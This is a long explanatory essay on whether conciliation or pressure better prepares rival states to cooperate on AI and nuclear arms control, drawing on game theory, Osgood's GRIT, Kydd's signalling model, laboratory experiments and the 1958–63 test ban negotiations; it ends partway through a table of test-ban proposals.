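# Easing Tension or Keeping Up Pressure: Which Better Prepares Rival Powers to Cooperate on Advanced Technology

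## What is the choice between easing tension and keeping up pressure?

When two rival powers develop a technology that is dangerous to both, each may one day need the other's help to control it. The United States and the Soviet Union reached that position with nuclear weapons, and the United States and China may be reaching it with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). An agreement may be years away, but in the meantime each government must decide whether to halt or continue weapons tests, whether to relax or tighten trade limits, and how hard to race for a lead. These decisions affect whether the rival will later cooperate, and on what terms.

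Deescalation means taking steps to reduce hostility or threat towards a rival before reaching any agreement, in the hope that the rival will come to trust the state taking them. Sustained pressure means maintaining burdens on the rival, threats or a capability lead so that the rival will later accept an agreement, or accept better terms. Both approaches have advocates in the debate over AI. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to stay well ahead, use part of its lead for safety work if necessary, and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object that this plan assumes China would not start a preventive war, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China without intolerable losses. They want the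 United States to work on safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race that China does not yet seem determined to run.

Some forms of cooperation need far more trust than others. A limit on development needs the most, because a state that keeps to the limit while its rival cheats may fall behind for good. Inspections reduce that danger but require each side to open its facilities to a competitor. For AI, Rendall and colleagues distinguish the problem of verifying a limit from the problem of getting states to accept the monitoring. A channel for reporting incidents, such as a hotline between capitals, requires much less trust, since a state loses little if the other side fails to use it honestly. States that cannot agree on limits may still be able to do joint research on safety. Rendall and colleagues think such research might succeed even if other initiatives fail, and that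 it would make it more likely that whoever first deploys superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) knows how to align it with human aims.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theorists have two simple models of this kind of problem. In both, states A and B each choose whether to hold back (cooperate) or race ahead (defect). The numbers below rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first in each cell. The rankings come from *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis.

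**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

**Stag hunt**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. Racing is the rational choice if they play only once, but holding back can become rational if they expect to keep playing indefinitely, because each can respond to the other's racing by racing in a later round.

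The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can run off after a rabbit. In this game, each side most prefers that both hold back, and a state has reason to race only if it expects the other to race. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, a good one in which both hold back and a bad one in which both race, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects. Jervis adds that a hunter who voices a suspicion makes the others more likely to defect, which gives that hunter more reason to defect too.

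The two tables differ only in whether a state ranks exploiting its rival above cooperating with it. A state is benign if it prefers mutual cooperation and hostile if it prefers to exploit. Trust is the probability that one state assigns to the other being benign. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) analyses a game in which each player knows its own type but not the other's. If either player's mistrust is high enough, conflict is the only equilibrium, even when both players are benign.

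The trust a state needs before it will hold back depends on how much it would be hurt if its rival cheated. Suppose A has the stag-hunt ranking, treats the numbers as real payoffs, and believes that a benign rival would hold back while a hostile one would race. If A's trust (the probability it gives to the rival being benign) is *t*, holding back is worth 4*t* + 1(1 − *t*) on average, and racing is worth 3*t* + 2(1 − *t*). The two are equal at *t* = ½, so A holds back only if it thinks the rival is at least as likely to be benign as hostile. If being cheated would be a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1, as it might be under a limit on a decisive weapon, A needs trust of ⅞. If being cheated would do little harm, with a payoff of 1.8, as with a hotline, trust of ⅙ is enough. These figures are illustrative, but they show why two states that could not sign a treaty may still manage to set up a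 hotline. The thresholds are minimums, because a benign rival will hold back only if it trusts A in turn.

A government may not know which payoff table describes its situation. During the Cold War, most game theorists modelled the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, used survey data from the US Senate and from people standing in for the Soviet elite to propose a "perceptual dilemma" instead, in which both sides liked mutual disarmament best but each believed the other would rather arm alone. Stand-ins are weak evidence about the Kremlin, and politicians have reasons to tell a survey that they favour disarmament. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, also accepted that superpower preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War. In the laboratory, Plous (1987), in a second article titled *Perceptual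 Illusions and Military Realities*, found that unilateral disarmament initiatives drew significantly more cooperation from subjects in a perceptual dilemma than from those in a true prisoner's dilemma, while a strategy of carrying on as before kept both groups competing.

The same argument has returned over AI. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous for everyone, including the winner, that states are in a stag hunt. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that this depends on how bad a state thinks losing control of AI would be. In their model, two states each pause or race, racing is assumed to carry a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a safe win is worth 1. If states consider the loss of control mild enough, fear of the rival's head start leads both to race, especially when they are evenly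 matched. If they consider it worse, the game becomes a stag hunt, and if they consider it worse still, each pauses whatever the other does. The model also has an uneven case, in which the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Nobody can measure those costs directly, and the outcome depends on how governments perceive them, so the model is more useful for setting out the possibilities than for determining which one applies. One of its variables is the winner's advantage over the loser, and Roussel and colleagues list hostility between the two states as one factor that increases it. A smaller advantage lowers the point at which pausing becomes rational. If that is right, improving relations now could change which game the two states are in, as well as what each believes about the other.

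### The security dilemma

Even two benign states can frighten each other. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. Jervis gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but that fleet could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever the British intended. States have few measures like window bars, which protect a home without alarming the neighbours.

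Governments often overlook the risk that building up arms will frighten a rival into doing the same. A later article by Jervis, *War and Misperception* (1988), quotes the reasoning of Richard Perle, a former US assistant secretary of defense, that if in doubt about Soviet intentions, the US should build up arms, because the worst that could happen was some wasted money. This reasoning leaves out the chance that a frightened Soviet Union would arm in reply.

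The dilemma is sharpest when being cheated would be fatal. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does. Opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb argued that the American margin of safety was wide enough for the country to wait, while supporters thought catastrophe was nearly certain if the Soviets got the bomb first. AI could revive this dispute in a worse form. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a sudden run of self-improvement could quickly give one state a decisive advantage.

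### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* contrasted two accounts of how conflicts come about, which are compared in MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*. In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes its rival, believing this will improve the rival's behaviour. The rival is frightened or offended and becomes more aggressive. The punishing state concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder, and two countries with minor differences end up in a serious confrontation. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions to an aggressor, which infers that threats work and asks for more. When the conceding state finally stands firm, the aggressor does not believe it.

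The two camps therefore give opposite advice. If a government halts its missile tests, a fearful rival has less to fear and may halt its own, but an ambitious one may use the pause to catch up and then press for more. Tightening an export ban could restrain an ambitious rival but convince a fearful one that it is under attack. Jervis says the two camps disagree less about theory than about what the rival wants, which is hard to discover. The United States asked Stalin what he wanted shortly after the Second World War, and British officials often discussed asking Hitler. British leaders wrongly treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and in Jervis's judgement their conciliation "helped destroy Europe".

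The MIT OpenCourseWare notes also suggest looking beyond the rival's aims. Concessions are riskier when the rival is strong, when it knows its claims are illegitimate, and when the thing conceded adds to its power to take more. Advanced computer chips probably belong in that last group, since a state can use them to build the next generation of AI.

Rising hostility does not show which model applies. Relations between the United States and Japan worsened throughout the 1930s in a pattern that resembles a spiral, but Jervis thinks the exchange of threats mostly revealed an existing conflict, since Japan would risk defeat rather than give up its dominance of China. Spirals can also occur without a mistake. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera identifies some that stem from a real security dilemma, in which each side understands what it is doing, so clearing up misunderstandings would not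 stop them.

Some rivals fit neither model. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, notes that the deterrence model assumes a greedy rival that knows it has nothing to fear from the defending state. But a rival can be both greedy and afraid, and a threat that restrains its greed may also make it more afraid. Jervis expects states to overestimate a rival's hostility more often than they underestimate it. That is some reason to discount a government's first impression of a rival, but it doesn't show whether the impression is wrong in any particular case.

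### What present conduct can change

A government's behaviour today can make an agreement more or less likely by changing what its rival believes, what each side gets if there is no deal, or how much time is left to reach one.

Either approach most obviously works by changing what a rival believes about a state. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) contrasts a state that wants to seem easy to live with, so that others will not arm against it, with one that wants to seem determined, so that others will concede more. Reassurance means persuading a rival that one is benign, and it takes costly signals, which are actions a hostile state would be less willing to copy. A bargaining state tries to show resolve, the willingness to accept losses or fight rather than concede. A gesture that helps with one of these aims can easily hurt the other.

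Pressure can also work without changing anyone's mind about motives, by lowering the rival's no-deal payoff. This is what a state gets if the two reach no agreement, and it sets the least that the state will accept. In the prisoner's dilemma table, B gets 2 if both race and 1 if it holds back alone. If sanctions cut B's payoff from a mutual race to 1.5, B still prefers racing to giving way. B does better to concede while A races on only if that payoff drops below 1. Jervis concludes that coercion that doesn't make deadlock the rival's worst outcome is likely to fail in the short run, because the rival can refuse, and to be dangerous in the long run, because the rival decides that it faces an aggressor. Pressure can help in a second way, by making a negotiated deal more attractive. In this example, the sanctions raise B's gain from moving to mutual restraint from 1 to 1.5.

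Both courses are slow, and an agreement may not remain possible. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware, and a limit that depends on monitoring a few large data centres would then be of little use. The role-playing exercises described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) also suggest that preparation takes a long time. The best chances of a good outcome came with early recognition of the problem, years of trust-building, and eventually treaties with rigorous verification. Such exercises reflect what their designers and players believe, so their results are at most suggestive. Still, waiting for a stronger position could mean missing the chance of an agreement, though pressure that slows a rival's programme may itself allow more time to reach one.

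### Tension and leverage

A government can ease tension with a rival without giving up bargaining power, though people often speak as if it could not. Tension is hostility between states and the expectation of conflict. Bargaining power, or leverage, is the ability to leave the other side worse off if there is no agreement, and friends can have a great deal of it over each other. President de Gaulle of France, as Jervis recalls, won concessions from his own partners by threatening to break up the Common Market, and the threat worked because they valued the partnership so much. A government can also insult and alarm a rival without being able to do it any real harm, which creates tension but no leverage.

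A state can ease tension and keep most of its bargaining power, for example by halting tests while remaining able to resume them. It may also gain leverage by relaxing trade restrictions, because a rival that profits from trade has something to lose if the trade stops. Jervis observes that statesmen know this and may resist closer ties for that reason.

A government can ease tension and keep up pressure at the same time or one after the other. Yoder notes that the United States bargains with China over Taiwan while remaining unsure whether China's wider aims are compatible with its own, so a state can apply pressure on one issue while offering reassurance on another. Aschenbrenner's plan is to gain a lead first and then negotiate. A state can also begin with small concessions and hold pressure in reserve, which limits what it loses if the rival takes advantage. For a government that cannot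 tell which model applies, Jervis recommends a policy that will not fail disastrously if its guess is wrong, combining firmness with a credible willingness to consider the other side's interests. He admits that neither officials nor scholars have fully worked out how to do this.

The choice is difficult partly because every threat meant to change behaviour contains a promise. "Stop or I'll shoot" works only if the listener also believes that stopping will prevent the shot. Yoder, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, uses the term "assurance" for the promise not to punish a rival that complies. A rival that expects punishment either way has no reason to make concessions.

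## How can a small concession show that a rival can be trusted?

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood published a plan for deescalation between the United States and the Soviet Union. He had noticed that the two governments quickly answered each other's moves in kind. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) describes a talk in which Osgood argued that every belligerent step drew another, which confirmed each side's worst image of the other and made disarmament talks seem futile. But friendly steps might be returned too. Early in 1961 the Soviets had made a gesture over a downed American reconnaissance plane, and President Kennedy had repeated that U-2 spy flights were over. Osgood saw a marked change in how editorials portrayed the two countries.

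Osgood named the plan GRIT, short for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, and called it "an arms race in reverse". One government takes a modest peaceful step without waiting for negotiations and invites its rival to do something comparable. If the rival does, the government takes a larger step, and so on. If the rival does nothing or takes advantage, the government has lost little and can return to its earlier policy. Osgood's examples included withdrawing from some foreign bases and changing the American early-warning system so that it served both sides, which would show that the United States did not mean to strike first.

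The magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six rules from Osgood's book. The risk a government takes with each step should depend on how far the rival has reciprocated. The steps should vary in place and kind, and include science, culture and economics as well as arms. The government should announce each step in advance, present it as part of a deliberate policy and openly invite a response, but the rival should not be able to predict the step before the announcement. The government has to be sincere, because Osgood expected both allies and enemies to see through a pretence. It should keep going for a considerable time, even if the rival does not respond at once or tension rises elsewhere.

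Announcing a small concession helps because a rival could otherwise miss or misread it. A rival that sees a few missiles leave service may assume they were retired because of their age or cost. An announcement also gives the rival a statement to check against what happens next, and Osgood insisted that words would be misunderstood until deeds clarified them. Continuing the concessions helps when a rival dismisses the first one as propaganda, because it will never learn otherwise if they stop.

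Small steps protect the side that goes first. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center explains that each step had to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security, but large enough to convince the adversary that something had really changed. These two requirements conflict, because a step that requires almost no sacrifice from a benign state may require almost none from a hostile one too.

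Later writers have disagreed about which requirement to relax. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, examines three unilateral initiatives from 1969 to 1991. Bidgood and Revill advise governments that want a response to choose steps that require sacrifice and are difficult to reverse, since these show a genuine interest in arms control. They also recommend discussing a step privately with the rival before announcing it, so that it looks less like a stunt. Osgood, by contrast, wanted the step to come as a surprise. Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that three cases can only suggest hypotheses.

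The political scientist Nicholas Wheeler raises the deeper objection that nothing in GRIT ensures that a state which behaves well on small matters will do so when the stakes and the temptation are greater. Bidgood cites this point in *Just GRIT and Bear It* (2021), which favours using GRIT between the United States and Russia. In 1980 Osgood published a revised list of ten criteria, with much more emphasis on protecting the initiating state from a rival that defects. Such protection limits the damage from misplaced trust, but it doesn't help a government tell whether a rival can be trusted.

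### Laboratory tests of GRIT

Psychologists tested whether people respond to this kind of conciliation. Svenn Lindskold, who reviewed the research in 1978, also ran several of the experiments. In one, reported in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978), 32 groups and 32 individuals played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against what they believed was another person. The opponent actually followed one of four programmes. In the GRIT programme, it stated its general intent, announced its particular choices in advance and retaliated to some extent if exploited. In the competitive programme, it used its announcements to deceive. In the third, it played tit-for-tat, copying the subject's last move without saying anything, and in the fourth it simply cooperated half the time.

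GRIT drew more cooperation than any of the other programmes, from both groups and individuals. The difference disappeared towards the end of the last ten rounds, when all four programmes were cooperating consistently and without announcements. So GRIT brought about cooperation sooner, but how the game had begun no longer mattered once the opponent had cooperated consistently for long enough.

It is hard to tell which part of GRIT was effective. The tit-for-tat opponent was silent, so GRIT's advantage over it may have come from talking. The samples were also small, with eight groups and eight individuals for each programme if the experimenters divided them evenly.

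A later experiment, *Styles of Announcing Conciliation* (Lindskold and Finch, 1981), tested how the wording of an announcement affects cooperation. Forty-eight people played a similar game against a simulated opponent. After ten rounds, some received a handwritten note from the opponent saying in effect "If you cooperate, I will." Others received a note saying that the opponent would cooperate, because that was how both could earn the most points, and the rest received no note. Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional one worked better, especially in the last ten rounds, when the opponent always cooperated and was easiest to exploit. *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965) had proposed a similar rule for governments, that an initiative is genuine only if it comes without a demand for something in return. Osgood's rules allow an invitation to reciprocate, which is milder than a demand.

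In these experiments, people responded to announced conciliation and didn't simply take advantage of it. But the opponent was a programme with no aims of its own, so the subjects could learn nothing true about its motives. Deceitful announcements did worse than GRIT, but they were lies about the next move, which subjects could discover straight away. A hostile state might instead keep a series of small promises to break a large one, which is the danger Wheeler had in mind. To deal with this danger, a government needs to know which promises a hostile state would be unwilling to keep.

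### Kydd's two-round model

The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied this question in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and the book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The 2000 article applies this result to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War.

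In the model, two states play the same game twice. Each knows whether it is benign or hostile, but not which its rival is. Both start with the same level of trust in each other, *t*. In the first round, they choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each then sees what the other did, revises its trust and chooses again. The two rounds differ only in their stakes. The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by α, so if α is 0.2, the first round matters a fifth as much. A first round with a small α might represent a brief pause in testing, and the second round a treaty limiting the weapons themselves.

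Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the model in a laboratory with simple payoffs that make it easy to work through. In the second round, each player received one of these amounts in dollars:

| What happens | Benign player | Hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 2/3 |
| The player defects, the rival cooperates | 2/3 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1/3 | 1/3 |
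| The player cooperates, the rival defects | 0 | 0 |

These are the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma again on a different scale, and the two types differ only in the top two rows. As in the earlier stag hunt, a benign player playing only once would cooperate only if its trust were at least ½, so two benign players with trust of ⅓ would both defect.

Adding an earlier round can change this. A hostile player always defects in the second round, because no round follows and it always gains more by defecting. But it may have a reason to cooperate in the first round, since a rival that thinks it is benign can be cheated later, when more is at stake. The outcome depends on trust and on how much is at stake in the first round.

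If trust is ½ or more and the first round is small, both types cooperate in it. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium because both types act alike. The hostile player forgoes a small gain from cheating in the first round to make a larger one in the second. Since both types cooperate, the concession doesn't reveal which type a player is, and benign players enter the second round with the same trust they began with. They still cooperate, and those facing a hostile rival lose as a result.

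If trust is below ½ and the first round is small, a benign player won't cooperate in the second round unless the first has raised its trust. If every hostile player imitated the benign ones, seeing a rival cooperate wouldn't raise trust, so imitation would gain nothing. Hostile players therefore imitate only some of the time, in a mixed equilibrium. With trust of ⅓ and α of 0.6, for example, the payoffs allow an equilibrium in which hostile players cooperate in the first round with a probability of 40%. Seeing a rival cooperate then raises trust from ⅓ to 5/9, and benign players go on to cooperate in the second round with a probability of 90%. The concession helps, but hostile players cheat some of the benign players who rely on it.

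If trust is low and the first round is of intermediate size, benign players cooperate in that round and hostile players defect, so each player knows for certain which type it is facing by the second round. Two benign players then cooperate fully, however little they trusted each other at first. A benign player facing a hostile one loses something in the first round but knows to defect in the second.

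If trust is low and the first round is large, neither type risks cooperating in it. The two sides then don't learn whether they can trust each other, so both types defect in the second round too.

In another equilibrium, everyone always defects, regardless of the level of trust or the stakes. Kydd, and later Yoder and Haynes, set this equilibrium aside because it seems unrealistic that benign states with enough trust in each other would settle on mutual defection when both could do better. That assumption may be too optimistic for governments with a long history of rivalry. If each is convinced that the other will ignore any gesture, neither has a reason to make one.

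### How large should the first concession be?

The limits of the intermediate range follow from the payoffs in the table, though the derivation here is not taken from Yoder and Haynes. Suppose that benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile players defect, so that a benign rival can tell a player's type from its first move.

Take the hostile player first. If it cooperates in the first round it gives up α/3 whatever the rival does, because it gets ⅔ instead of 1 from a cooperative rival and 0 instead of ⅓ from one that defects. In return, if the rival is benign, it can cheat in the second round and get 1 instead of ⅓. The rival is benign with probability *t*, so this reward is worth 2*t*/3 on average. The hostile player would rather not pretend if the cost is at least as large as the reward:

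α/3 ≥ 2*t*/3, or α ≥ 2*t*.

The benign player stands to gain the same reward. By cooperating in the first round it can have mutual cooperation in the second if the rival is benign, and so get 1 instead of ⅓. But its first-round cost is lower. It loses α/3 if the rival is hostile and gains α/3 if the rival is benign, because it likes mutual cooperation better than cheating. Its average cost is therefore α(1 − 2*t*)/3, and it will cooperate if this is no larger than the reward:

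α(1 − 2*t*)/3 ≤ 2*t*/3, or α ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

A first concession therefore separates the two types when α lies between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). Once trust reaches ½, α has no upper limit, because a benign player no longer expects to lose by cooperating.

| Trust (*t*) | Smallest first round that separates the types | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| ⅓ | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
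| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

These limits agree with the predictions Yoder and Haynes list for the eighteen combinations of trust and stakes in their experiment. With trust of ⅓, they expect the types to separate when α is 0.8 or 1, and hostile players to imitate benign ones some of the time when α is 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. When α is 2, a benign player is exactly at the upper limit and so is indifferent between cooperating and defecting; they list this as a case in which everyone defects. With trust of ½, the lower limit is 1, and they expect the types to separate when α is 1 or 2. With trust of ⅔, the lower limit is 1.33, and the types separate only when α is 2.

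There is always some concession that would work, as Kydd claims, but the range of such concessions becomes very narrow when trust is low. Halving trust narrows it by more than three-quarters, because a benign player's only advantage over a hostile one is that it gains from meeting another benign player in the first round. When it thinks such a meeting is unlikely, it expects to lose nearly as much from the concession as a hostile player would.

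This is a serious difficulty for governments, because they would have to estimate both trust and stakes. Suppose two states think their trust in each other is 0.1, when it is really 0.08. A concession worth 0.22 of the final agreement looks right to them, but at the true level of trust a suitable concession is worth only 0.16 to 0.19, and a benign state would refuse the risk. With trust near ⅓, an error of the same size would hardly matter. Yoder and Haynes report that offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, call this a "Goldilocks problem". In their view, real concessions are nearly always either too dangerous for a benign state or small enough for a hostile one to fake. In the model a suitable concession does exist, but at very low trust offensive realists may be right that governments would rarely find it.

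The lower limit also bears on Osgood's preference for small steps. A step worth less than 2*t* of what comes later is safe to take, but a hostile rival may be happy to match it. Its size matters in relation to the later prize, so the same halt in weapons tests could be convincing before a modest agreement but worthless before one that would leave a state at its rival's mercy. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, see this problem in American attempts to promise that powerful AI would not be used to threaten other countries' survival. The gains from breaking such a promise might be so large that an aggressive government would behave well until it had the power to break it. They think the task is easier if rivals are unsure that AI would bring such power, since partial reassurance might then be enough to avert a preventive war.

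A well-chosen concession can also reveal that a rival is hostile. If the rival defects when a benign state would have cooperated, the government learns this and loses less than it would have in the larger round. Kydd does not assume that suspicious states are usually mistaken. In his 2005 book, he argues that most Western mistrust in the Cold War was justified because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy.

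The two-round model gives little guidance on when in a rivalry to try a concession. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) extends this line of work to successive generations of players who may misread what happened before them. In that model, costly reassurance makes conflict less likely to start between two non-aggressive sides, but does not change how long a conflict lasts once it starts. If that carries over to states, concessions are more useful before relations break down.

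### The Yoder and Haynes experiment

Yoder and Haynes tested whether people behave as Kydd's model predicts. They ran 18 sessions at Purdue University with 321 subjects, nearly all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. In each game, a computer randomly paired two subjects and assigned each to be benign or hostile. Both learned the chance that the other was benign, which was ⅓, ½ or ⅔. The first-round stakes varied from 0.2 to 2. After the first round, subjects saw what the other had done, guessed the other's type, earning 50 cents if they were right, and said how confident they were. They then played the second round.

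The design favoured cooperation. If subjects had played exactly as the model predicts, benign players would have cooperated in the first round in 17 of the 18 combinations, and pairs of them would always have cooperated in the second round in 14. Yoder and Haynes included the higher levels of trust partly because cooperation in preliminary trials with trust of ⅓ was far lower than predicted.

The mechanism worked in the direction Kydd expected. As the first-round stakes (α) rose, both types cooperated less, but hostile players dropped out sooner, and their cooperation fell sharply between α = 0.2 and α = 0.4. Benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals when α was 0.2 and nearly 85% when it was 2. If the three levels of trust came up equally often, about half of all players were benign, so cooperation at the lowest stakes revealed very little about a player's type. Subjects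 raised their trust more when the other player cooperated at higher stakes. As a result, benign pairs were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

But players cooperated much less than the model predicts. Across all levels of trust, second-round cooperation between benign players peaked at just over 40%, when α was 0.6. With trust of ⅔, it peaked at 54%, when α was 1, although in theory players this trusting should always cooperate. With trust of ⅓, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time even at stakes between 0.4 and 1. Some of those failures fit the theory, since hostile players have reason to imitate benign ones at 0.4 and 0.6, and benign players have reason to be wary, but the theory predicts no failures at 0.8 and 1.

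Kydd wrote that benign states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". Yoder and Haynes found that low initial trust made benign players less willing to take the first step and less likely to end up cooperating, so they reject the claim that initial trust makes no difference. They note that this does not refute the model's logic, because the range of suitable stakes in the model also shrinks as trust falls. But their subjects did worse than the model predicted even where the range was wide, so a narrow range cannot be the whole explanation.

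Part of the explanation seems to be pessimism. In conditions where benign players should have cooperated in the first round, given how the other subjects actually behaved, they defected 43.4% of the time. With trust of ⅔ and α of 0.6, cooperating in the first round earned an average of 91 cents, compared with 65 cents for defecting. The defectors also learned less from what they saw. After a rival cooperated, their trust rose by 0.189, compared with 0.254 among subjects who had cooperated themselves, and they guessed the rival's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79%. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that some subjects may have disliked risk, but that would not explain the poorer guesses. They conclude that some people habitually assume the worst, but that the situation does not force everyone to do so.

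### From students to governments

Students playing for a dollar may decide differently from governments making choices about weapons. Yoder and Haynes cite earlier research in which undergraduates and military officers made different choices, gathered different amounts of information and reacted differently to uncertainty. They respond that civilians, not military officers, make foreign policy, and that an abstract game with fixed payoffs leaves less room for such differences than the realistic scenarios in that research.

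They are more confident in the direction of their results than in the size. If experienced officials reason more carefully than students, they should follow the model more closely. The pattern found among students should then hold for officials too, but officials might cooperate more often, so the 54% figure is a poor forecast for any real pair of governments.

Governments would probably do worse than the laboratory subjects, who knew the exact odds that the other player was benign, the exact stakes and what the other player had done. A government has to estimate all three, and its rival may have reason to mislead it. Subjects who were cheated lost only a few cents, but a government may fear for its country's survival, and that fear could make it more pessimistic than the subjects were.

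But governments can talk to each other, explain a move and try again with the same partner after a failure, none of which the experiment allowed. Osgood's rules rely on all three, and in Lindskold and Finch's experiment a single handwritten note was enough to increase cooperation. Governments also decide in groups, and Lindskold and Collins found that GRIT worked as well on groups as on individuals. Experiments like these cannot show how often such methods would succeed between real rivals, but they give a reason to doubt that low trust alone makes the attempt hopeless.

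## Did conciliation bring about the 1963 test ban?

Supporters of GRIT often point to the Limited Test Ban Treaty. On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union and announced a conditional halt to American nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Eight weeks later, after nearly five years of failed negotiations, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. But the Soviet Union had already refused much the same treaty from the West three times. Whether conciliation brought about the treaty depends on why the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted it in 1963.

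### The moratorium of 1958–61

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested nuclear weapons in the open air, and the fallout alarmed people around the world. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the halt was conditional on the United States and Britain stopping too. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year if the others did. All three rushed through some last tests in September and October, and formal talks on a permanent ban opened on 31 October.

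The moratorium lasted nearly three years without a treaty or inspectors. The United States probably gave up less than it seemed to. Eisenhower's science advisers had predicted that by the end of 1958 the country would be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon, and Eisenhower also wanted the rest of the world to stop seeing Americans as warmongers. In spring 1960, negotiators came close to a treaty banning all but small underground tests, with a temporary halt to those as well. The leaders were to settle the remaining questions at a summit in Paris, but on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed.

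By the summer of 1961 Kennedy and Khrushchev were in a crisis over West Berlin, and both faced demands from their armed forces to resume testing. Kennedy told the National Security Council in early August that "we should clearly resume testing fairly soon", but he worried about the reaction at the United Nations. The Soviet Union resumed first, on 1 September. A Soviet diplomat told an American counterpart that it was reacting to Kennedy's military build-up and to the more advanced American weapons programme. Kennedy resumed underground tests two weeks after the Soviets did, saying privately that they had "spit in our eye three times". He resumed atmospheric tests the following April. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

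### The dispute over inspections

Instruments that detect an underground explosion may not distinguish it from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to inspect a certain number of suspicious sites in the Soviet Union each year. In 1960 it asked for 20 inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. The Americans lowered their request to 12 to 20 in 1961 and to eight to ten in 1962. The Soviets withdrew their offer in November 1961, as Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records, and renewed it in December 1962 at two or three. An April 1963 newspaper report, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the latest Western offer at about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. In March, Khrushchev had told the British ambassador that he would not add any inspections to his offer.

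The two sides were so close that the number of inspections was probably not the main obstacle. Khrushchev regarded the inspectors as spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had wanted inspections partly to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. The American position rested partly on a mistake. The Air Force office that tracked foreign tests had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and its work was so secret that the error took years to come out.

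There was also a misunderstanding. When Khrushchev renewed the offer in December 1962, he believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had said two to four inspections would be enough. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Khrushchev had made what he called a serious step towards the Americans, and they asked for more.

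A treaty that left out underground tests would avoid this dispute, because countries could detect other tests without sending inspectors. Both sides had proposed versions of such a treaty.

| Date | Proposal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 1959 | West: ban atmospheric tests first and widen the ban later | Soviet Union refuses and insists on a complete ban |
| September 1961 | West: ban atmospheric tests, with no inspectors | Soviet Union refuses |
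| November 1961 | Soviet Union: ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and halt underground tests indefinitely, with no inspectors | West refuses |
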